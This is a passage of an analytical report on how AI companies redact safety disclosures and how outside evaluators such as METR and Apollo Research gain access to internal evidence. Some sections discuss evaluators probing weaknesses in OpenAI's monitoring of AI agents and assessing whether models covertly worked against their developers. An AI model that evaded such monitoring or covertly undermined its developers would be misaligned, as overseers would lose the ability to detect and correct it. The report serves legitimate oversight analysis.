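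### Alternatives to deletion

A writer can often protect a detail without deleting it. Replacing an exact figure with a range is the simplest way, but the company should choose the ranges in advance. A single limit such as "fewer than 5%" can hide a large rise. If the company always reports one of the same bands, such as below 1%, 1% to 3%, and 3% to 10%, readers will see when the rate moves into a higher band. If even a band would help attackers of a particular system, the company could keep "fewer than 5%" and promise to announce any substantial rise.

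Readers can also combine ranges to learn more than the writer intended to reveal. Suppose a company says that its current classifier misses between 1% and 3% of dangerous requests, and elsewhere that a cheaper one misses three times as many, between 5% and 10%. Dividing the second range by three gives 1.7% to 3.3%, so the current classifier must miss between 1.7% and 3%. The writer should also say whether a range expresses uncertainty about the true figure, as METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does, or hides a figure the company knows exactly, as "between 1% and 3%" may.

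Counts are useful when the content is too dangerous to publish but the scale isn't. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing filters included the number of unprotected exchanges, how long the gap lasted and how many exchanges a model flagged as high-risk. Readers can work out from the numbers in The Next Web that the model flagged about nine exchanges per million, without seeing any of them. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict, which showed readers that the discovery had changed its assessment. A count needs a total for comparison and an explanation of who or what did the counting. Anthropic used a model, which may have missed some exchanges. Small counts can also expose people, since "one of two vice-presidents objected" barely protects anyone.

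Some details are sensitive only temporarily. The company can state in the redaction note when it will reconsider withholding them, for example when engineers replace the classifier or after 12 months, whichever comes first. It also has to keep the original text, as California requires for five years, so that it can release the details later.

A passage can often be made more general without losing its point. When Anthropic objected that a minor criticism in METR's March review revealed too much about how training had changed between two models, METR reworded it. Readers still learned that the changes might be large enough to weaken one of Anthropic's arguments. In the November report, METR referred to unreleased models by code names such as Model 2 and Model 3 instead of Anthropic's internal names, so readers could still follow each model through the report. But METR also gave the months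 in which training finished, so a rival could estimate how often Anthropic completes a new model.

Finally, the writer can say which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies, states in one sentence near the top that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR gave more detail when a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5. He listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

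These statements are easiest to make when the hidden evidence didn't affect the conclusion. If it did, the writer should say what they would have concluded without it. METR did something similar with public evidence in its March review, saying it would have been less confident that Opus 4.6 posed little risk if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company could likewise write that, without a redacted test, it would have called the risk "low" instead of "very low".

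### Two public versions of the invented launch

The invented company that delayed a launch to improve a cheaper classifier can show the difference between good and bad redaction. Suppose that the classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and that the company publishes its account on day 42, 30 days after the launch. An over-cautious company might publish this:

> We delayed the launch of [redacted], in line with our safety framework, after tests showed that [redacted]. The framework requires that [redacted]. Senior staff considered several options, and [redacted] decided to take more time. Our engineers improved [redacted], and further tests confirmed that the system met our standards. We launched on [redacted]. We have removed some details for security and commercial reasons.

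A better version would use the same decision record and the sorting rule that the company had already applied to it:

> We planned to launch the model on day 0 with a new, cheaper classifier for blocking requests for help with biological weapons, and had approved this plan 30 days earlier. On day −3, the cheaper classifier missed three times as many dangerous requests as our current one in a test of 1,000. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Our framework says that a replacement safeguard must work at least as well as the one it replaces. This rule had been in force for seven months, and a member of staff cited it on day −2. We could have launched on time with the current classifier, but it would have cost more to run than we had planned. One colleague expected little misuse and preferred to launch with the cheaper classifier and repair it later, but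 our framework did not allow this. On day −1, the executive responsible for the framework decided to delay the launch and improve the cheaper classifier, partly to save money. That day, a member of staff wrote that without the rule we would have launched on day 0 and repaired the classifier by day 30. No customer, regulator or recent incident had raised the problem. Four engineers left a product feature and added a second check for requests that the cheaper classifier could not classify confidently. On day 11, the improved system missed no more of 1,000 new requests than the current classifier had missed in the first test. An engineer tested it in all our customer products, on partner platforms and in contractor accounts. We launched on day 12. The system costs more to run than we had planned, but less than the current classifier would have. We have withheld exact miss rates, which would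 help attackers judge the system, and say only that it missed fewer than 5% of the test requests. We have also withheld the settings of the second check, which would help attackers and competitors, and exact running costs, which would let readers calculate one of those settings. Our claim that the new system works as well as the old one depends on the withheld miss rates, which an outside reviewer has seen. Our claim that the rule stopped us from launching with the weaker classifier does not depend on anything we have withheld. We will reconsider these redactions within 12 months, and will report any substantial rise in the miss rate sooner.

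Every sentence in the short version could be true, but a company whose framework had changed nothing important could publish almost the same paragraph. The short version doesn't fully cover any of the 13 fields in the decision record. Several of its redactions protect nothing, because the rule is in a public framework and customers know when the model launched. It gives a single explanation at the end for every deletion, so a reader can't ask why a public rule would be a security risk.

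The short version is also misleading because it attributes the delay only to the framework, when the delay was partly a commercial choice. The longer version includes the commercial reason, which makes the framework look slightly less powerful but the account more believable. Omitting that reason could also cause legal trouble, because SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks.

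The longer version reveals little more that an attacker could use. An attacker learns that there is a second check and that the system missed fewer than 5% of test requests, but not which requests get through or how often the second check runs. Neither person in the dispute is named, although their colleagues may guess who they were. Outsiders can compare the rule with the published framework and the launch date with public records, but they have to trust the company about the messages and the original plan.

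The sentence about chance, which lets readers rule out luck, took the most care to write. It says that chance would produce a difference this large "less than once in 1,000" tests. The exact figure, for 60 misses against 20, is roughly once in 200,000. A reader who knew that figure, the number of requests and the threefold ratio could work out that the current classifier misses about 2%, which is the number the company was trying to hide. With the published wording, the reader can work out only that the rate is above about 1%.

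## Giving outside evaluators access to what the public cannot see

The company in the invented launch withheld its classifier's exact miss rates and told readers that an outside reviewer had seen them. That reassures readers only if the reviewer could check the rates and was free to object in public. Since 2025, AI companies have let outsiders see much more of their internal evidence, but they have been slower to give up control over what those outsiders publish.

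### How an outsider can vouch for hidden evidence

A reviewer who reads an unredacted report can confirm that the hidden passages exist and say whether they support the conclusion. METR did this in March 2026, when it found Anthropic's five redactions broadly reasonable. But the reviewer still depends on the company for all the evidence behind the report. In the invented launch, a reviewer could read that the improved system missed 20 of 1,000 test requests but not know whether the engineers had run the test five times and reported the best result.

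The reviewer has to choose some of the evidence, because a company that chooses all of it can leave out every case where it bypassed its framework. Suppose a company changed its safeguards 200 times in a year and claims that every change went through its framework, but 10 bypassed it. A reviewer who picks 20 changes at random and traces each one through the company's records has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. With 50 changes, the chance is 95%.

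Even a random sample can't include changes that the company left off the list. To find them, the reviewer needs another source that might mention them, such as staff messages or interviews. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders work inside a company.

Companies have reached that point in roughly five steps, each of which lets the evaluator choose more of the evidence:

1. **Testing the model.** OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments mainly as tests of models that confirm or add to the company's safety claims.
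2. **Reading the unredacted report.** METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025.
3. **Seeing the evidence behind the report.** METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, drew on an internal critique of the report and on some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research. METR also had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.
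4. **Attacking internal systems.** METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. They could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.
5. **Working inside the company.** An embedded evaluator stays for months and can follow up on whatever looks odd.

Evaluators at the second and third steps rely heavily on the company's honesty. After the 2025 review, METR's reviewers acknowledged that they had assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that their methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review.

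METR has also tried to assess whole companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. This approach can cover models that a company uses but never releases, and an evaluator who has seen four companies can tell whether one company's monitoring is unusually weak.

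### Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers

Anthropic requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and withholds important evidence, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic arranged reviews anyway. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

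Under the policy, Anthropic consults its Board and needs the Trust's approval when choosing a reviewer. The reviewer must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have the aims its developers want. The reviewer must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic says it should not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

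The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. These minimum rules don't cover future jobs or former colleagues, such as Karnofsky, who used to work with METR. Banning every such tie would leave few qualified reviewers in a small field, but reviewers could list their ties.

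Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It can divide a report among several reviewers as long as each section is seen by at least one of them. It may withhold a passage from reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, such as its right to treat information as confidential. Sensitivity and the risk of a leak are not sufficient reasons. Reviewers must keep confidential information private but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

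In practice, METR has needed more than 30 days. It began reviewing the February report on March 6 and published its review nine weeks later, on May 8. It published its reviews of the August report on October 20 and November 5.

Reviewing a model months after its release limits what the review can do. METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a way that led to catastrophe, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR's own conclusion rested partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in an important field. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February, so the review supports the conclusion much more strongly than it supports that decision.

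About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover outcomes, so an auditor could confirm that the chief executive approved a risk report and that the Trust approved the report's reviewer, even if the report's argument was poor. The check is narrow, but it suits process disclosure well because readers of a published account can't verify facts such as dates and approvals themselves. The policy doesn't promise that Anthropic will publish the auditor's findings.

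### Employees as readers of the full report

The 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted risk report can notice things an outsider would miss. An engineer who worked on a safeguard will know if the report describes it too generously or leaves out a time it failed. But employees depend on the company for their pay and careers, so they need a safe way to object.

Anthropic staff can report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or they can go to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and updates the Board every quarter on these reports, including those it could not substantiate.

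If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public, so a serious breach could remain private. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Someone who knows about an unpublished breach can therefore criticise the company, though they presumably still have to protect confidential details.

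### Who decides what evaluators publish

METR explains that it reviewed the February risk report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which let the company redact sensitive information from the review. Because they were still testing the process, Anthropic could also veto publication entirely. It did neither, even though METR criticised the report's reasoning and its account of a staff survey. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

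If a company can secretly veto bad reviews, readers learn little from a good one, even if the veto was never used, because they would not have seen a bad one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, people could have asked where it was. But they could not have seen whether the possibility of a veto had led METR to soften its wording.

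In September 2026, both companies appeared to give up this kind of control. Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. One of those people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

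The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

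OpenAI's statement didn't match the terms of its summer pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI may have been describing its other evaluations, but an evaluator would have needed to read the contract before relying on that description.

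Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If such a contract defines confidential information to include test results, training methods and staff conversations, the company has close to a veto over publication, even without an explicit veto clause.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for outside evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, the evaluator METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would probably help most in assessing how a framework shapes engineering work, since staff may be the only people who know what a team had planned before someone cited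 one of its rules.

### The arrangements that followed

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact what they publish, but they may challenge the redactions publicly. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

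OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI promises assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training).

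| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Visibility of redactions | Funding and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the content | METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, but accepts free use of models. It also evaluates Anthropic's rivals |
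| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear | SecureBio is a nonprofit; any payment is unclear |
| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and checks on behaviour, with less access than METR | More limited rights than METR | Unclear | Faculty is a commercial firm; payment is unclear |
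| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear | Goodfire is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying |
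| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR will publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI says evaluators can generally disclose major redactions | The same as for METR's work with Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's tests of alignment after a model's main training | Transluce will publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear | Unclear |

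Anthropic's tiers mean that "embedded evaluator" can describe very different relationships. METR can publish a harsh finding without Anthropic's permission, but SecureBio needs approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Requiring a new evaluator to get approval before publishing may prevent accidental leaks, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable while its future freedom depends on the review. Anthropic could avoid this by using its approval power over first reviews only to protect confidential details.

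In November, METR published a heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat that this work was separate from the programme and had begun well before it. The report is therefore a poor test of how Anthropic will treat reports by the embedded team.

METR depends less on AI companies for money than an ordinary contractor does. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it says it does not accept payment for assessing risks. But it still needs the companies' consent for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

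Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, and it may be. But evaluating a possible future buyer is still a potential conflict of interest, and Anthropic's rules for reviewers might not cover it because they address existing financial interests.

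### How OpenAI's terms compare with Altman's pledge

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the November terms much weaker. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessments were narrow, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

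OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Apollo's agreement shows what the restrictions mean in practice. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Suppose an engineer tells them that a monitor was off for a week:

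1. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation.
2. Apollo can look for records that confirm the story. If it finds them, it can publish the finding, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence.
3. If it finds none, it can publish the finding only if OpenAI formally confirms it.
4. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. It cannot publish what the engineer said.

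OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because the engineer might be wrong and a published mistake would be hard to correct. The rules also bar OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But they leave OpenAI in control of the claims that are hardest to document. OpenAI will also probably learn which unapproved employees approached Apollo, and this could discourage others from coming forward, just as pilots would file fewer reports if an aviation reporting system told their airline who had contacted it.

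Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four organisations good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's stronger commitment. The terms support his conclusion, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues and read their messages without asking for approval. OpenAI could still meet the commitment later, because it calls these assessments a first phase.

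The access is still valuable. METR can choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It can sample checkpoints and transcripts to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's task as finding gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

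All four assessments are about models, tests and safeguards, and none of the announced tasks is to check whether the Preparedness Framework changed a decision. Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which may help, but the reasons for an intervention are more likely to be in messages and meetings. The public could learn a lot about OpenAI's models from these reports and still not know why staff let the cybersecurity test continue on June 27. Anthropic's agreement covers more, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

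### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI's employees have a recent reason to be careful when they talk to evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation.

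OpenAI said the three fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It said they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

Balesni and Korbak both link OpenAI's decision to their contacts with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost its trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

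In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

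Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. OpenAI has not said what information the employees mishandled or which rule they broke, and Korbak has no written reason that he could publish. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment. Both explanations could be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain internal evidence can easily say more than the rules allow, and a company may enforce those rules more strictly against a critic.

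On October 8, the three sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz quotes their recommendations in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations.

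Clear rules would help, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An employee who doesn't know which facts they may share will probably share too few, and the evaluator will not know what is missing. OpenAI could write a list of permitted subjects, name someone who can quickly answer questions about it, and promise not to punish honest mistakes made while discussing those subjects.

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI instead signed the new agreement with METR about six weeks later. But Korbak responded to the November announcement by calling Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio reported his response on November 18, and its report included no fuller explanation of the dismissals from OpenAI.

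### How much access is safe

Apollo's assessment illustrates the case for giving evaluators the same access as employees. One claim Apollo will examine is that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use. OpenAI can give Apollo the cases its monitors flagged, but if the monitors missed something and an engineer joked about it on Slack, Apollo may never find it. With an employee's access, an evaluator could search Slack for such comments, ask the engineer what happened and check the original logs.

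Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This makes it much easier for evaluators to find evidence that nobody thought to give them. It may also protect employees, who don't have to decide alone whether an ordinary conversation is a leak.

The main objection to broad access is security. Reuters reports that the companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and banning people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In OpenAI's summer pilot, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

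Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. Unlike a stolen key to public models, stolen checkpoints from an unreleased model would be a serious loss. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on its own systems.

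The number of extra readers is less worrying, because at least 200 Anthropic employees already receive the unredacted risk report and METR's six evaluators add at most 3%. Employees can also take secrets to rivals, but evaluators differ mainly because their organisation may be working for several rivals at once. Anthropic and METR deal with this by separating the embedded team even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

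Separation prevents METR's staff from freely comparing what they learn at different companies. A complete ban on working at two companies would be more limiting, because it would make another study like the *Frontier Risk Report* very difficult if it required embedded evaluators.

Anthropic also cites the risk of leaks to explain why METR normally cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The company says it generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough. Architecture is valuable to competitors, but it can also affect whether a model reasons in words that people can monitor. OpenAI can similarly limit Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. An evaluator can work within such limits if it is allowed to tell readers which questions it could not answer, as Apollo plans to do.

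Six people could not check everything even with full access. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". But a small team can answer a narrow question well, as the example of 50 safeguard changes shows, and evaluators could sample a company's decision records in the same way.

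### When a company can refuse

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate their access. Krell adds that bank examiners work in larger teams, rotate staff, and draw on decades of examined procedure.

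The White House accord does little to change this. It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but Reuters notes that it does not specify how to carry out the reviews. Signatories could comply with either embedded teams or brief visits. The accord is also voluntary, so evaluators cannot use it to demand documents.

A law requiring audits could give evaluators a right to see evidence, but legislators would still have to decide who appoints and pays the auditor, and who controls the report. If each company could hire its own auditor and approve the report, it would keep much of the influence it has now. An auditor appointed by a regulator would have less reason to please the company. The regulator could receive the full findings and publish a version with marked redactions.

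Anthropic writes in its own policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. It suggests that independent bodies could do this voluntarily until governments act. Under that arrangement, a company could not simply switch evaluators because it disliked the questions.

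Courts can already demand evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may obtain internal messages that OpenAI has not shown to its embedded assessors. As with Boeing, though, those messages would come out only after the harm, and the company would have reason to dispute what they mean.

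## Judging whether a published account is informative

Most people will never have an evaluator's access, so they have to judge a company's framework from what the company publishes. They can start by comparing the wording of its policy with that of other companies' policies.

### What a policy's text can show

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for twelve developers. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 0% (no mention of the practice) to 100% (an exemplary description). One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the scores.

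| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column is based on the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices into its framework would score 54%, three times the median. (An earlier version of the paper gave 52%.) Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible. They also note that on 16 criteria the best framework came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies, they suggest, may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

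The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so its 34% doesn't cover the 2026 rewrite. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The most useful finding for process disclosure is that vague wording limits what outsiders can verify, and Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to phrases such as "we may consider" for this reason. For example, Google DeepMind's second framework described one threshold as substantially accelerating AI progress, such as doubling it, compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The third version uses "historical rates" as the comparison and gives no figure. Outsiders could have tested a claim about doubling, but they would struggle to show that a company had misjudged "substantially". In its draft framework,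 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final version says only that it "may" do so.

Companies have a legal reason to write this way. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

Even a precise policy is weak evidence of what engineers do. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company could raise its score from 18% to 54% by rewriting its policy, without changing its engineers' work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that break their promises and underrate careful ones that publish little. They suggest that future researchers compare the policies with practice, using model reports, case studies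 and interviews.

### What METR found by checking a survey

METR made that kind of comparison when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research, but its tests had become too easy. On one set of internal research tasks, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher.

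Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around the model. According to the report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

The model's system card disclosed that five people had at first given other answers and that Anthropic had asked them by direct message to clarify. Anthropic told METR that four of them then put the chance below 50%, and that the fifth never answered the question directly and "was clearly answering something different".

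METR called the report's wording "not accurate". It suggested saying that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

The miscount matters less than the fact that Anthropic followed up only on worrying answers. METR had no reason to think the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of them. But following up this way could correct only overestimates of the model. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have found out.

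METR objected mainly to the survey itself. Because the lowest answer was "below 50%", 15 people who each saw a 1% chance would have given the same result as 15 who each saw a 45% chance. A 45% chance would hardly support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how much AI affected their own work, since its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would have missed the danger that progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments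 while people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless accepted the report's conclusion, relying on its own test results for the model and on months of uneventful public use. Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough. If METR had relied only on the report, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR published two versions of its review. The first assessed the original report, and the second assumed Anthropic would correct the report's wording. In the second, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still found the evidence inadequate. A company can describe weak evidence accurately, so readers need to judge the description and the evidence separately.

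Readers could not have learned any of this from the scores for policy texts. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 77% for its commitments to share evaluation results, the highest score of any company. That score may well be fair, because Anthropic published the survey result and gave METR the details needed to criticise it.

### Why a company's best example is weak evidence

Readers of the survey result at least knew that it came from 16 people. When a company publishes one case in which its framework changed a decision, readers usually don't know how many other decisions the company could have chosen from. Even an accurate account may describe the only decision the framework changed.

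A calculation with invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose that frameworks are either strong or weak, that a reader initially thinks each equally likely, and that every company reviews 20 decisions a year under its framework. Each review ends in one of four ways, with these probabilities:

| Result of a review | Strong framework | Weak framework |
|---|---|---|
| The rule delays or changes the plan | 20% | 5% |
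| The company grants an exemption | 5% | 10% |
| An executive overrules a safety objection | 5% | 10% |
| Nothing changes | 70% | 75% |

Suppose first that every company with at least one delay or change publishes its best example. A company with a strong framework has a 98.8% chance of having one to publish (1 − 0.8²⁰), and a company with a weak framework has a 64.2% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reading an example therefore raises the probability that the framework is strong by only 11 percentage points, from 50% to 61% (98.8 ÷ (98.8 + 64.2)).

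Even with identical text, the example would be much better evidence if an outsider had picked the review at random. A randomly chosen review is four times as likely to end in a change under a strong framework as under a weak one (20% against 5%), so an example of a change would raise the probability that the framework is strong to 80%.

Now suppose that two companies each publish a complete count, and an outsider verifies it. Company A reports four delays or changes, two exemptions, one overruled objection and 13 reviews in which nothing changed. To weigh this evidence, the reader multiplies the ratios from the table, one for each review:

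4⁴ × (½)³ × (70/75)¹³ ≈ 13

The count is about 13 times as likely under a strong framework, which gives a 93% probability that the framework is strong. Company B reports one change, two exemptions, three overruled objections and 14 reviews in which nothing changed. Its count is about 0.05 times as likely under a strong framework, which gives a probability of 5%. Yet both companies could have published the same truthful account of a single delay.

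| What the reader learns | Probability that the framework is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
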